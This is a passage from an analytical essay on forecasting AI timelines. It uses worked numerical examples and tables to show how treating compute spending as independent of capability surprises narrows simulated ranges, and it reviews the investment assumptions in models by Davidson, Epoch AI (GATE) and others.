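Researchers also disagree about what to count. The same essay puts advances that let models handle much longer texts in a separate category. One such method, from 2019, made long texts practical but did worse than the original design on texts of the same length. A measure of the compute needed to reach a fixed score would count that as a step backwards, although the method let developers build products that earned money. The input meant to capture progress therefore misses some of the progress that investors respond to.

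A steady rate of progress doesn't show that spending is unimportant. In Davidson's type of model, ideas get harder to find, so research inputs have to keep growing for algorithms to improve at the same pace. Threefold progress before and after 2022 could mean that the extra money made no difference, or that it was just enough to make up for harder problems. These explanations lead to different forecasts if investment stalls. A forecaster who extends threefold progress to 2030 while assuming that spending flattens is relying on the first explanation, usually without having checked it.

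## What fixed inputs do to simulated ranges

A forecaster who leaves out how spending responds to results can still get the central forecast right, but the range around it may be about half as wide as it should be. That would understate the chance of a very early or very late date. The example below shows why the range is too narrow. All of its numbers are illustrative, including the strength of the response.

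### Five years with exogenous spending

Spending on the largest training run grows by 0.3 orders of magnitude a year, which is about a doubling. Hardware and algorithms together add another 0.5. Spending growth also varies at random from year to year with a standard deviation of 0.1. (The standard deviation measures how far draws typically fall from their average. In a normal, bell-shaped distribution, about two-thirds of draws fall within one standard deviation and 90 percent within 1.645.)

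Each year's model also brings a capability surprise, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The forecaster has to measure surprises in the same unit as the other quantities to add them together. A surprise of +0.2 means that the model performs as well as people would have expected from a model with about 1.6 times its effective compute. Surprises average zero, because otherwise people would adjust their expectations, and one year's surprise doesn't predict the next. Their effects last, since later models keep whatever made an earlier one unexpectedly good.

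The central forecast for the total gain over five years is 5 × (0.3 + 0.5) = 4.0 orders of magnitude. Variances (squared standard deviations) of independent quantities add, so five years of spending noise contribute 5 × 0.1² = 0.05 and five surprises contribute 5 × 0.2² = 0.20. The total variance is 0.25, which gives a standard deviation of 0.5 orders of magnitude.

The 90 percent range is 4.0 plus or minus 1.645 × 0.5, or 3.2 to 4.8. A milestone that needs 5.0 orders of magnitude is two standard deviations above the centre, so the chance of passing it within five years is about 2 percent. The chance of gaining less than 3.0 is the same.

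Real forecasts often specify spending this way. *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs* lists Epoch AI's default range for yearly spending growth as 34 to 91 percent and the tournament superforecasters' range as 6.4 to 11 percent.

*An exact framework for uncertainty quantification in Monte Carlo simulation* (2013), a paper on simulating how particles move through matter, explicitly requires that the inputs and their probability distributions do not depend on how the simulated system evolves. Local temperature breaks this rule, since the particles may heat the material they pass through. One can couple the simulation to a second model that calculates the temperature, but in practice this means rewriting much of the code. AI forecasts are much smaller programs, so the work of coupling is a weaker reason to leave it out.

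### Letting spending respond

Now suppose that each surprise changes spending growth in every later year by half the surprise's size. After a surprise of +0.2, spending grows by 0.4 a year instead of 0.3, or 2.5-fold instead of twofold. After a surprise of −0.2, it grows by 0.2, or 1.6-fold.

A surprise in year one still adds its own size to the five-year total, but it now also adds half its size to spending growth in each of years two through five. Its weight in the total is therefore 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3. A surprise in year five comes too late to affect spending within the period, so its weight is still 1.

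| Year of the surprise | Later years it affects | Weight in the total | Weight squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 6.25 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Multiplying a random quantity by a weight multiplies its variance by the weight squared. The squared weights add up to 22.5, so the surprises contribute 22.5 × 0.04 = 0.90 to the variance instead of 0.20. Adding the spending noise of 0.05 gives a total variance of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.97. The 90 percent range is 2.4 to 5.6.

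The centre has not moved, because surprises still average zero. But the chance of passing 5.0 has risen from 2 percent to 15 percent, and so has the chance of falling below 3.0. A forecaster who plans only for the central case can treat spending as exogenous with little harm, but one who does so when deciding how much to prepare for an early date would underestimate the probability by a factor of nearly seven.

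The capability gains from this additional spending do not count as a second surprise. If investors also responded to those gains, the range would be even wider.

The gap between the two versions grows with the length of the forecast. Both have a standard deviation of 0.22 after one year, but after ten years it is 0.71 in the exogenous version and 2.27 in the responsive version. A longer lead time narrows the gap. If money takes an extra year to become a trained model, so that a surprise in year one first affects the run of year three, the responsive version's five-year standard deviation is 0.79 and its chance of passing 5.0 is about 10 percent.

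### When the response is negative

Exogenous ranges can also be too wide. Suppose a good surprise slows spending growth by a fifth of the surprise's size in each later year, and a bad one speeds it up. The weights become 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and their squares sum to 2.2. The variance is 2.2 × 0.04 + 0.05 = 0.138, so the standard deviation is 0.37.

For any response strength r, the sum of the squared weights is 5 + 20r + 30r², which gives these results:

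| Response strength | Standard deviation | 90% range | Chance of passing 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.37 | 3.4 to 4.6 | 0.4% |
| 0 (exogenous) | 0.50 | 3.2 to 4.8 | 2% |
| 0.25 | 0.72 | 2.8 to 5.2 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 0.97 | 2.4 to 5.6 | 15% |

The range is narrowest at about −0.33. Below −0.67 it becomes wider than the exogenous range, because people overreact to each surprise, correcting by more than the original error.

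A negative response is plausible when developers aim for a fixed level of capability, as Nvidia's shareholders may have feared after DeepSeek's release. A developer who wanted exactly 4.0 by year five could cancel a first-year surprise by cutting spending growth in each of the four remaining years by a quarter of the surprise's size. The response would also be negative if a government restricted large training runs after seeing an alarming model.

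Disappointment can also increase effort. Astral Codex Ten recounts Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument against Bio Anchors. Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, argued that if current methods were going to take until the 2050s to pay off, people would work hard to find better ones and would probably succeed sooner. The slow futures in the forecast would therefore be less likely than they looked. The argument has not really been tested, because deep learning paid off quickly and nobody needed a replacement.

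A positive response is more plausible when funders are unsure whether larger models will be worth buying, because each result then changes their estimate of the return. It also requires that developers can get the chips and power they want. If they can't, good news raises chip prices and spending on chips, but buys less additional compute than the example assumes.

The sign can differ between firms. BERT was bad news for Microsoft but led to more spending across the industry. The sign can also change during a forecast. Ordinary good results might attract money until one result is alarming enough to bring in regulators.

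### When good and bad news have unequal effects

So far, good and bad surprises of the same size have changed spending growth by equal and opposite amounts, which is why the centre stayed at 4.0. But companies that have signed long contracts and ordered buildings can't easily cut spending after one poor model. Suppose instead spending growth rises by half the size of a good surprise but falls by only a fifth of the size of a bad one.

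A normal surprise with a standard deviation of 0.2 has an average absolute size of 0.16. Half of the surprises are good and raise later growth by an average of 0.08, while the rest lower it by an average of 0.032. Each surprise therefore adds an average of (0.08 − 0.032) / 2 = 0.024 to spending growth in every later year. The first surprise affects four later years, the second three, the third two and the fourth one, so these ten yearly effects add 0.24 to the total. The average five-year gain is 4.24 instead of 4.0, or about 1.7 times as much effective compute.

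The distribution also becomes lopsided, with about an 18 percent chance of passing 5.0 and about a 6 percent chance of falling below 3.0. If spending responded more to bad news than to good, these probabilities would be reversed and the average would fall to 3.76. Spending could respond that way if developers relied on lenders who stopped lending after a disappointment. The four large technology companies have been spending nearly all the cash they generate, so the balance between the two cases may be changing.

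Feedback can also move the centre because people may respond to expected progress as well as to surprises. Davidson estimated the time from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. His model gave about 12 years with rising human investment alone, and about five when partial automation also sped up research and raised economic output, which increased spending on training runs. That automation is part of the central forecast, so its effects don't cancel out over many simulations as the effects of surprises do.

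### Correlated inputs

Two inputs can move together without either responding to the other. Spending and algorithmic progress, for example, may both depend on whether scaling keeps working. Suppose each has a standard deviation of 0.5 over five years. If the forecaster draws them independently, the variance of their sum is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 and the standard deviation is 0.71.

Correlation measures how closely two quantities move together, from −1 to 1. It adds a term to the variance equal to twice the product of the correlation and the two standard deviations. At a correlation of 0.6 the term is 2 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.30, so the variance is 0.80 and the standard deviation is 0.89. At a correlation of −0.6 the term is −0.30 and the standard deviation falls to 0.45.

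With a centre of 4.0, the correlation of 0.6 raises the chance of passing 5.0 from 8 percent to 13 percent. It leaves the median unchanged but adds 0.31 orders of magnitude at the 95th percentile, which about doubles effective compute, and 0.44 at the 99th. Henke (2024), in *Improvements on the Development of Correlated Input Variables for Monte Carlo Simulation*, describes the same pattern in project cost estimates, where the error from leaving out correlation generally grows with distance from the median.

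Running more simulations does not fix an unsupported assumption that the inputs are independent. *The Creation of Puffin, the Automatic Uncertainty Compiler* (2021) describes an analyst who knows only that each of five quantities is between 0 and 1. Drawing them independently gives a precise probability that all five are high, but the analyst has no evidence that they are independent. Suppose each has a 10 percent chance of being high. All five are then high in about one in 100,000 simulations if they are independent, and in about one in ten if they always move together.

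Adding a correlation is technically fairly easy. Henke reviews the widely used Iman-Conover method, which reorders the values drawn for each input until they have the desired rank correlation, leaving each input's own distribution unchanged. Clemen and Reilly (1999) show how to add one with a copula, a function that joins separate distributions into a joint one. In their example, a single parameter sets how strongly two quantities with differently shaped distributions depend on each other. Choosing that parameter is harder, because it requires an opinion about why the inputs would move together.

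Forecasters of AI progress have started to correlate some inputs. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), by the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, correlates how fast AI improves at coding with how fast it improves at choosing research directions. In 17 percent of its simulations, each doubling of AI's boost to research takes less than about 0.7 times as long as the one before, counting only improvements in choosing research directions. The share is 35 percent among simulations in which AI surpasses the best human programmers in 2027. Some of that difference comes from the correlation and some from parameters that affect both stages. Compute and research staff, however, enter the model as input time series, so an impressive simulated system speeds up research but apparently does not change the compute budget.

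Dependence between inputs can also shift the median when some combinations are impossible. Davidson's best guess was that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need 4 orders of magnitude more effective compute than AI able to do 20 percent of them. But if the more capable AI could be trained with only 3 orders of magnitude more than today's largest run, the gap can't be 4. Ruling out such combinations lowered the median gap in his simulations to about 3.3 orders of magnitude and the median time to cross it from about five years to about four.

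When spending responds to surprises, the two become correlated. In the five-year example with a response strength of 0.5, total spending growth and the sum of the surprises have a correlation of 0.76. The variance of 0.95 consists of 0.20 from the surprises themselves, 0.05 from spending noise, 0.30 from the changes in spending that the surprises cause, and 0.40 from spending and surprises moving in the same direction. The exogenous version includes only the 0.20 and the 0.05. *Analytic sensitivity analysis for models with correlated input variables* (2017) gives a general formula for separating contributions in this way.

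A forecaster could therefore get the right five-year range by drawing spending and capability jointly with a correlation of 0.76. After two years, however, the correlation is 0.41, because spending has had only one year to respond. A forecaster who models the response directly gets the right correlation at every date.

### Why wider input ranges are a poor substitute

Forecasters who suspect that their ranges are too narrow often just widen them. In the example, the response does make total spending less certain, raising its five-year standard deviation from 0.22 to 0.59. But if the forecaster uses 0.59 and still draws spending independently of the surprises, the combined standard deviation is 0.74, only about halfway from 0.50 to 0.97.

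To reach 0.97 with independent inputs, the forecaster would have to raise the standard deviation of spending growth to 0.87. The 90 percent range for spending after five years would then run from 1.2 to about 840 times today's level, compared with about 3 to about 300 times when the response is included. This would correct the total but make the spending forecast wrong, which would mislead anyone who used that forecast by itself, such as a chip supplier.

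The correction would also be wrong at other dates. If the forecaster adds enough independent noise to every year to match the five-year range, the one-year standard deviation becomes 0.44, twice what it should be, and the ten-year standard deviation becomes 1.38 instead of 2.27. If the response is negative, widening the range moves it in the wrong direction.

The most practical objection to treating spending as exogenous is that it makes forecast updates too small. Suppose the first year brings a surprise of +0.2 and the forecaster revises the five-year total. With exogenous spending, the new central forecast is 4.2, however wide the input ranges are. With a response strength of 0.5, it is 4.6, because investors will react to the surprise. Correcting the forecast after each major model release would therefore not make up for leaving out the response.

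Widening the ranges is still better than doing nothing when the forecaster knows neither the sign nor the size of the response. Wider ranges at least show readers that the forecast is uncertain, though they can't show which outcomes are likely to occur together.

### Changing one input at a time

Modellers use sensitivity analysis to find which inputs account for the uncertainty in a result. The most common method is to set every input to its central value, move one to a low and then a high value, record the change in the result, and repeat for the next input. *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (2026), a review of methods for valuing investments under uncertainty, observes that most practitioners use the term to mean only this method. Modellers usually show the results in a tornado diagram, a stack of horizontal bars with the longest at the top.

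In the five-year example, this method would rank the response strength as unimportant. With every surprise held at its central value of zero, there is nothing to respond to, so the total is 4.0 whether the response strength is −0.2 or 0.5, and the bar for response strength in the tornado diagram has no length. But when the surprises vary, raising the response strength from −0.2 to 0.5 increases the chance that the total passes 5.0 from 0.4 percent to 15 percent.

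This happens because the two inputs interact, so changing both has a different effect from the sum of changing each alone. With a response strength of zero, a first-year surprise of +0.2 adds 0.2 to the total. Raising the response strength to 0.5 without a surprise adds nothing, but doing both adds 0.6.

Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017) explain the problem geometrically in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*. With three inputs, the possible combinations fill a cube. Moving one input at a time from the centre reaches the middles of the faces but never the corners, where several inputs are extreme together. All the points lie within a sphere that fills about half the cube. With ten inputs, the corresponding sphere fills only 0.25 percent of the space. They call varying one input at a time perfunctory unless the model has been proved linear.

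In the later journal version of their paper, Saltelli and colleagues report that 42 percent of the highly cited papers they reviewed failed to explore the inputs properly. Modellers may prefer to vary one input at a time because they then know what caused any change, and because a model is less likely to crash near its usual settings. Saltelli and colleagues also suggest a less respectable reason, that an honest analysis may produce a wider range than the person who commissioned it wants to see.

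Methods that vary all the inputs together are better, but they can still miss the effect of the response strength. One standard measure is the share of the result's variance that would disappear, on average, if the analyst learned the true value of one input. That share is zero for the response strength in this example, because the average total is 4.0 at every response strength. The analyst needs a measure that includes interactions, such as the total-effect index, which counts all the variance an input is involved in. A simpler option is to rerun the Monte Carlo simulation at several response strengths and compare the ranges, as in the table above.

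Epoch AI ran 10,000 simulations of Davidson's model with sampled parameter values and published a ranking of how much each parameter matters. Its *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the ranking as "a superficial sensitivity analysis". In a self-published critique, *The Validation Crisis*, Saks (2026), an engineer who builds trading systems, objects that the analysis changes roughly 70 parameters one at a time. Seventy parameters form 2,415 pairs, any of which might interact.

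This is a fair criticism of the ranking, but it doesn't affect the simulated ranges, which come from varying the parameters together. Saks also objects that Davidson treats compute, algorithms and feedback from research as independent, but that seems too strong. According to *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the model calculates compute and automation from its own output at each step, while the size of the workforce is among the few quantities that follow an outside path. The objection applies better to the parameters that set the strength of these links.

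### Hobbhahn's criticism of Bio Anchors

In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research wrote that the Bio Anchors model was probably overconfident because it treated core variables such as the price of compute and algorithmic efficiency as "static singular values rather than distributions that change over time".

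Cotra used a very wide distribution for the compute that transformative AI would require, but every simulated future had the same growth rates. Hobbhahn assumed faster algorithmic progress and a lower compute requirement, among other changes, and his best-guess median was about 2036 instead of 2052. He still used single values for the growth rates, so he added the missing uncertainty by hand. The 10th to 75th percentiles ran from about 2025 to 2052 in his adapted model and from about 2028 to 2058 in his personal forecast. The second range is three years wider, which seems modest for an error he considered important. By December 2023 he thought the median for artificial general intelligence was 2030 or earlier.

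Replacing a fixed growth rate with a distribution can greatly widen the simulated range. Suppose that the 0.5 orders of magnitude a year from hardware and algorithms has a standard deviation of 0.1, and that each simulation draws one rate and keeps it for all five years. The error accumulates in the same direction every year, so it contributes a standard deviation of 0.5 to the total. With exogenous spending, the overall standard deviation rises from 0.50 to 0.71. Over 30 years, the same uncertainty would contribute a standard deviation of 3 orders of magnitude.

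Astral Codex Ten argues that using distributions would have allowed a formal sensitivity analysis, which would have identified algorithmic progress as a crucial term. The blog notes that Bio Anchors gave less than a 10 percent chance to timelines as short as today's median. The argument is right about algorithmic progress, which affects the date directly, so even changing one input at a time would have shown its importance. But a sensitivity analysis would not have shown that spending responds to results, because Bio Anchors had no term for that response.

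Hobbhahn's phrase "change over time" could mean that a distribution gets wider for later years, or that it depends on what has already happened in that simulated future. Only the second kind of distribution would capture a response to earlier events. He didn't specify which he meant, and he was writing about hardware prices and algorithms, not spending.

For Bio Anchors, the response of spending might have mattered less than either fix, because the compute requirement was so uncertain. Suppose the requirement has a standard deviation of 3 orders of magnitude. Combining it with the five-year example gives a standard deviation of 3.04 with exogenous spending and 3.15 with a response strength of 0.5, a negligible difference. Over ten years, the figures are 3.08 and 3.76. The response matters much more in forecasts that tie capability to a narrower requirement, and most in forecasts of spending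 itself.

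## Writing spending as a response inside the model

The five-year example used about the simplest possible response rule, in which spending growth changes by a fixed fraction of each capability surprise. Most forecasters who have built real models use other methods. Some publish results for specified spending paths without modeling the response. Others let growth jump when AI passes a milestone, or simulate investors who weigh the returns. More elaborate methods can represent more of what investors have done, but each added part needs a numerical estimate, and there is little evidence for most of these estimates.

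### Conditional runs

A forecaster who can't predict how investors will react can assume a level of spending instead. They can choose a few compute paths, run the rest of the model on each, and publish each result with its path. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* does this with a single path, on which developers "just keep scaling". The revenue of the leading AI developers, which had been tripling every year, would pass hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030, and training the largest models would take gigawatts of power. These projections hold only as long as investment keeps growing.

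In an essay on lead times, Epoch AI also describes a slower path. It estimates that OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of computing hardware in mid-2025 and that this stock was growing 2.2-fold a year, which would bring it to $1 trillion in about 2030. Because larger projects take longer to plan and build, Epoch AI expects the stock to reach that size in about 2035 instead. With hardware growing more slowly, developers would run fewer or smaller experiments and find new algorithms more slowly, so AI progress would slow as well.

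That last effect is easy to forget when writing a conditional run. In the earlier example, effective compute has to rise by four orders of magnitude, with hardware contributing 0.15 a year and algorithms 0.35.

| Spending growth, in orders of magnitude a year | Years needed if algorithms keep improving by 0.35 | Years needed if algorithms slow along with spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 throughout | 4.0 | 4.0 |
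| 0.25 throughout | 5.3 | 6.0 |
| 0.5 for two years, then none | 6.0 | 8.2 |
| None | 8.0 | 12.3 |

In the last column, algorithmic progress falls linearly from 0.35 a year when spending grows by 0.5 to half that when spending is flat. The halving is an assumption, but some slowing is likely, since most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. A forecaster who changes only the spending underestimates how long the flat path takes by more than four years.

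Conditional runs don't require a theory of how investors behave, and readers who disagree about spending can look up the path they believe in. They also make a forecast easier to check, because anyone can later take the path closest to what developers spent and see whether the rest of the model was right.

Conditional forecasts give no probabilities for the spending paths they assume, so a reader who wants the chance of an early date has to weight the paths. If those weights ignore how good the models on each path turn out to be, the reader is again treating spending as exogenous. People also quote the numbers without the condition, as they did with Aschenbrenner's spending figures.

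### A threshold

In Davidson's 2023 model, AI's demonstrated value makes investment grow faster at a single moment, called wake-up. At each step, the model uses the size of the largest training run to calculate what share of cognitive tasks AI could automate, weighting tasks by what people earned doing them in 2020. Spending grows at its original rate until that share reaches about 6 percent, then at a higher rate until the largest run is using as many of the world's chips as it realistically can.

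The *Takeoff speeds report*, the full document behind Davidson's summary, gives the reasoning and the rates. Davidson thought that AI well short of human generality could add tens of trillions of dollars a year to world output. The semiconductor industry was then earning about $550 billion a year, and the AI chip market was perhaps $20 billion. Once governments and large companies recognized this gap, he expected them to increase spending as fast as chip production allowed.

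| Period | Growth of spending on the largest run | Multiple per year |
|---|---|---|
| Before wake-up, 2022 to 2030 | about 75% | 2.1 |
| Just after wake-up | about 97% | 2.6 |
| Once the largest run can't take a bigger share of chips | about 22% | 1.25 |

The rates are continuous, so 97 percent means multiplying by about 2.6 (e^0.97), not by 1.97. The first row follows from Davidson's guess that the cost of the largest run would rise 400-fold, from about $10 million in 2022 to $4 billion in 2030. If investors had not woken up by then, training runs would grow only as fast as the world's total computing capacity.

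The 97 percent is the sum of 22 percent growth in the world's supply of chips and 75 percent growth in the largest run's share of them. For the 22 percent, Davidson looked at the revenue growth of TSMC, the leading maker of advanced chips (14 to 29 percent), the growth of munitions output during the Second World War (20 to 45 percent) and the time it takes to build a chip factory (which suggested 14 to 35 percent). He narrowed each range by judgment and averaged the midpoints. The 75 percent is shakier, since elsewhere in the document he argues for a tenfold rise in the share every two years, or about 110 percent. He described all these numbers as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data".

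The fast phase has to end because the largest run can use only a limited share of the world's computation. Davidson put the realistic maximum at 10 percent of the world's computation in a year, which a developer could reach by using 30 percent of all chips for four months. He expected the largest run in 2030 to be one to two orders of magnitude below that. With growth of 75 percent a year, the run would reach the maximum in three to six years.

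Wake-up therefore changes near-term spending less than the name suggests. Over five years, spending grows about 42-fold without wake-up and about 128-fold if it happens at the start, a factor of three. The cost of the largest runs has grown about 2.5-fold a year, close to the rate Davidson expected after wake-up, so we can't tell from spending data alone whether investors have woken up.

A threshold for faster spending needs only a measure of automation, a few growth rates and a ceiling on spending, and it produces futures in which better models attract more investment. Davidson's median date for AI that could do all cognitive work was 2043, compared with 2053 in Bio Anchors, although both used the same distribution for the compute required. Faster investment explains only part of the difference, because Davidson also allowed larger maximum budgets and let partly automated research speed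 up further progress.

The most serious objection is that nobody can observe the threshold. By Davidson's rule of thumb, AI able to automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks could add about $10 trillion a year to world output, so 6 percent would be worth around $3 trillion. Models in late 2026 may well be able to do that much work, but companies have to reorganise before the value appears, and no statistic measures what AI could do if they did. Davidson expected investors to respond earlier, after seeing impressive demonstrations, and Microsoft invested its first billion dollars in OpenAI when language models could automate almost nothing.

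The threshold also depends on assumptions that have nothing to do with investors. The modeller sets the compute needed for full automation and the gap between 20 percent and full automation, and the code calculates the lower milestones from these. It places 5 percent automation below the 20 percent level by 2.5 sevenths of the gap, which is 1.4 orders of magnitude if the gap is four and 2.5 if the gap is seven. If a forecaster decides that full automation needs a thousand times more compute than expected but leaves the 20 percent estimate alone, wake-up comes about one order of magnitude of effective compute earlier.

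The investors in Davidson's model never lose interest, because the share of tasks that AI can do never falls during a simulation. The model also leaves out delays in training and deploying AI. Davidson adjusted by eye for these delays and for possible sudden jumps in capability. For the time from 20 percent to full automation, the simulations gave a 10th to 90th percentile range of 0.8 to 12.5 years, and his adjusted range was 0.3 to 20 years.

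### A random switch

A modeller who doesn't know what will change investors' minds can treat the change as random. Spending growth is either slow or fast, and each slow year ends with some chance of switching to fast growth. For example, slow growth might be 0.15 orders of magnitude a year (1.4-fold), fast growth 0.5 (3.2-fold), and the chance of switching 20 percent.

| When the switch comes | Growth over five years, in orders of magnitude | Multiple of today's spending | Probability |
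|---|---|---|---|
| End of year 1 | 0.15 + 4 × 0.5 = 2.15 | 141 | 20% |
| End of year 2 | 1.80 | 63 | 16% |
| End of year 3 | 1.45 | 28 | 13% |
| End of year 4 | 1.10 | 13 | 10% |
| Too late to matter | 0.75 | 5.6 | 41% |

Spending most likely rises 5.6-fold, but there is a 20 percent chance that it rises 141-fold. The median rise is 13-fold. Averaging the growth rates over all these futures gives 0.26 a year, or a 21-fold rise, a rise that can't happen in this model.

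The forecast changes sharply with news about the switch. If two years pass without one, the two highest outcomes become impossible and the probability of an outcome of 5.6 rises to 64 percent. If the switch comes at the end of the first year, an outcome of 141 is certain.

So far the switch is an exogenous input. It becomes a response if its probability depends on capability. Suppose a model clearly beats expectations in one year out of three, and the chance of switching is 40 percent after such a year and 10 percent after any other. The overall chance is still 20 percent, so the table stays the same, but two-thirds of the switches now follow a year when a model beat expectations. Fast spending and unexpectedly good models therefore tend to occur together. This widens the range for effective compute but not the range for spending, so checking only the spending range would not distinguish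 the two versions.

Busts are just as easy to add to the model. If fast growth has a 10 percent chance of returning to slow growth at the end of each year, the probability of the 141-fold rise falls from 20 to 15 percent.

The method's main weakness is that the yearly chance of a switch has to be estimated from very little data, perhaps one or two past switches. If the true chance is 10 percent instead of 20, the probability of ending at 5.6 rises from 41 to 66 percent. Two speeds are also a crude description of a boom, though a modeller can easily add a third.

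### Investors who optimise

In *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of AI and the world economy, an imaginary planner chooses the best way to divide the world's output, including how much to spend on AI. The model has no separate response rule for spending.

The AI development module turns money into effective compute. The planner can buy chips, pay for research on chips or pay for research on algorithms. For algorithms, with efficiency S and research spending R,

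growth rate of S = θ × S^(−φ) × R^λ

The constant θ sets how productive research is, and λ sets how strongly its output depends on spending. When φ is positive, each further gain is harder to find. Better algorithms get more out of every existing chip, while better chip designs improve only new purchases. About 30 percent of the chip stock wears out or becomes obsolete each year.

Buying chips quickly costs extra. Let u be the capacity added in a year as a fraction of the existing stock. The cost per unit, relative to an unhurried purchase, is

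[(1 + a × u)^χ − 1] / (χ × a × u)

Here a sets the rate of investment at which building quickly becomes expensive, and Epoch AI uses values of χ above 2. For illustration, if a is one year and χ is 3, adding half the existing stock in a year costs 1.6 times the ordinary price per unit. Adding an amount equal to the whole stock costs 2.3 times the ordinary price, and adding three times the stock costs 7 times.

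The automation module turns effective compute C into the share of work tasks that AI can do. The modeller chooses the compute T needed for full automation and the number of orders of magnitude Δ below T at which the share starts to rise from its initial value f₀. Between those points,

share = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × [log₁₀ C − (log₁₀ T − Δ)] / Δ

If T is 10^36, Δ is 4 and AI starts out doing 10 percent of tasks, a model trained with 10^34 operations can do 55 percent. The planner can also get more out of a smaller model by giving it more computing time on each task. One or two orders of magnitude of extra running compute substitute for roughly one of training compute, up to a limit.

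In the macroeconomic module, people and AI systems produce output by performing the tasks. Tasks complement one another, so the ones AI can't do limit how much the rest add to output. The planner divides output between consumption, chips, the two kinds of research and ordinary capital such as buildings, to maximize the discounted value of consumption over all future years. More automation produces more output, some of which pays for more compute. The planner also buys chips today because of what full automation will eventually be worth.

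*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that, with this foresight, the best investment in AI for 2025 is $25 trillion, or 24 percent of world output. That is about 34 times what the four largest technology companies plan to spend on capital projects in 2026. The world pays about $50 trillion a year in wages, and AI could eventually do most of that work, so spending this much to get there sooner is justified in the model.

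By default, the planner knows exactly how many tasks each amount of compute will automate, so capability surprises can't occur. An optional add-on gives the planner several possible automation curves, each with a probability. The curves are identical at first, and then all but one flatten out. For example, the planner might give a 30 percent probability to AI stalling at 30 percent of tasks, 30 percent to stalling at 60 percent of tasks, and 40 percent to full automation. Until AI reaches 30 percent of tasks, the planner learns nothing from new models about which curve is right. Once a model passes that point, the planner rules out the lowest curve and rescales the other two to 43 and 57 percent. Once a model passes 60 percent, the planner is certain of full automation. At each stage, the planner invests according to its current probabilities.

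This is more principled than a fixed coefficient because the size of the reaction depends on what investors believed beforehand. But Epoch AI assumes the true curve always reaches full automation, so investors only ever get good news. The add-on can therefore delay a boom but can't produce a bust. A forecaster worried about disappointing AI models in 2027 would have to change that assumption first.

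Potlogea and Ho tested a version of the model in which investors saw a 50 percent chance that AI would never do more than 30 percent of tasks. They also greatly reduced the return on research that investors take into account, because developers can't capture all the benefits of their discoveries. Investment fell from 24 to about 15 percent of world output, almost entirely because of the uncertainty, but this was still more than $15 trillion.

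Epoch AI's lead-time essay calls the $25 trillion figure dubious, although it comes from Epoch AI's own model, GATE. Investors facing uncertain returns would rather scale up tenfold, see what the new models earn and then decide again. GATE also treats hurried construction as expensive when it is often impossible, so a planner in the model with enough money can get any number of chips at once. Potlogea and Ho suggest other explanations for the gap between the model and actual investment, including fear of regulation or taxes and conformism, and don't know which matters most. They take the result as some evidence that the world is investing too little. The evidence is weak, because the model would produce the same gap if it left out something that holds back real investment.

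The model has no rival firms, so it can't represent reactions like Microsoft's alarm at Google's BERT. It is better suited to comparing scenarios than to forecasting spending. For example, a modeller can run it with and without a tax on chips or a cap on training runs and see how an investor who plans ahead would adjust their other choices.

### Timeline models of 2025 and 2026

Most recent forecasts of AI timelines still take compute growth from outside.

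| Forecast | Source of compute growth | Can a simulated result change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025) | Trend since 2010 | No |
| AI Futures model (2025) | Time series that the forecasters supply | Apparently not |
| Sequoia's extension of METR's trend (2026) | None stated | No |
| Davidson's model (2023, updated in 2025) | Preset rates, plus growth of the simulated economy | Yes |
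| *GATE* (2025) | Planner's choice | Yes |

The AI Futures model takes compute as given. This is defensible in simulations where research accelerates within a year or two, because a data centre ordered in response would not be running in time to matter. The assumption is imperfect even there, since a developer could move chips from customers to research much sooner. In slow simulations, investors have time to react several times, and a run of unimpressive models would probably reduce spending. The forecast's early dates may therefore be about right and its late dates too early.

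Extending METR's trend in task length doesn't avoid the problem, because the trend partly reflects past growth in compute. Suppose developers have to keep raising spending on training runs 2.5-fold a year, from GPT-4.5's $400 million, to stay on the trend. Sequoia's forecast of agents that can do a year's expert work by 2034 would then require a $1.5 trillion training run, and its forecast of a century's work by 2037 would require one of about $24 trillion. Better algorithms might make that much spending unnecessary, but the forecaster would have to argue that they will.

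### Brakes

Any rule that lets good news raise spending can run away unless the modeller limits it. The limit that matters soonest is usually time. Epoch AI estimates how long a developer has to wait at each scale of investment in compute:

| Investment in compute | What the developer has to do | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | About 0 |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | About 6 months |
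| $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Build a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Get a chip factory upgraded | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Get a new advanced chip factory built | 4–5 years |

Overall, each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year. Epoch AI's date of 2035 for a trillion-dollar stock is consistent with a simple rule. OpenAI's 2.2-fold step, which takes a year at the starting scale, takes one more year for every order of magnitude by which the stock has already grown. If x is that number of orders of magnitude, the stock grows each year by

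0.34 / (1 + x)

Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion then takes 10.2 years instead of 5.3. The added year is uncertain. The same essay also gives eight months per tenfold increase as its estimate and four months as plausible, which would reduce the total to 8.6 and 7.0 years. Developers can sometimes go much faster, as when the AI company xAI built its Colossus cluster of over 100,000 chips in 122 days.

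Longer lead times also weaken the feedback, because investors have to wait longer to see what their money bought. Ignoring training time, the loop from spending to a new AI model and back could run ten times in five years with a lead time of six months, but only twice with a lead time of two and a half years. A response strength that fitted the small training runs of 2020 would therefore be too high for a $30 billion project, unless the modeller includes the delay separately.

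These delays apply to a developer's whole stock of chips. The largest training run can grow faster than the stock for a while by using a bigger share of it, and Epoch AI thinks this could keep training compute growing fivefold a year for another year or two.

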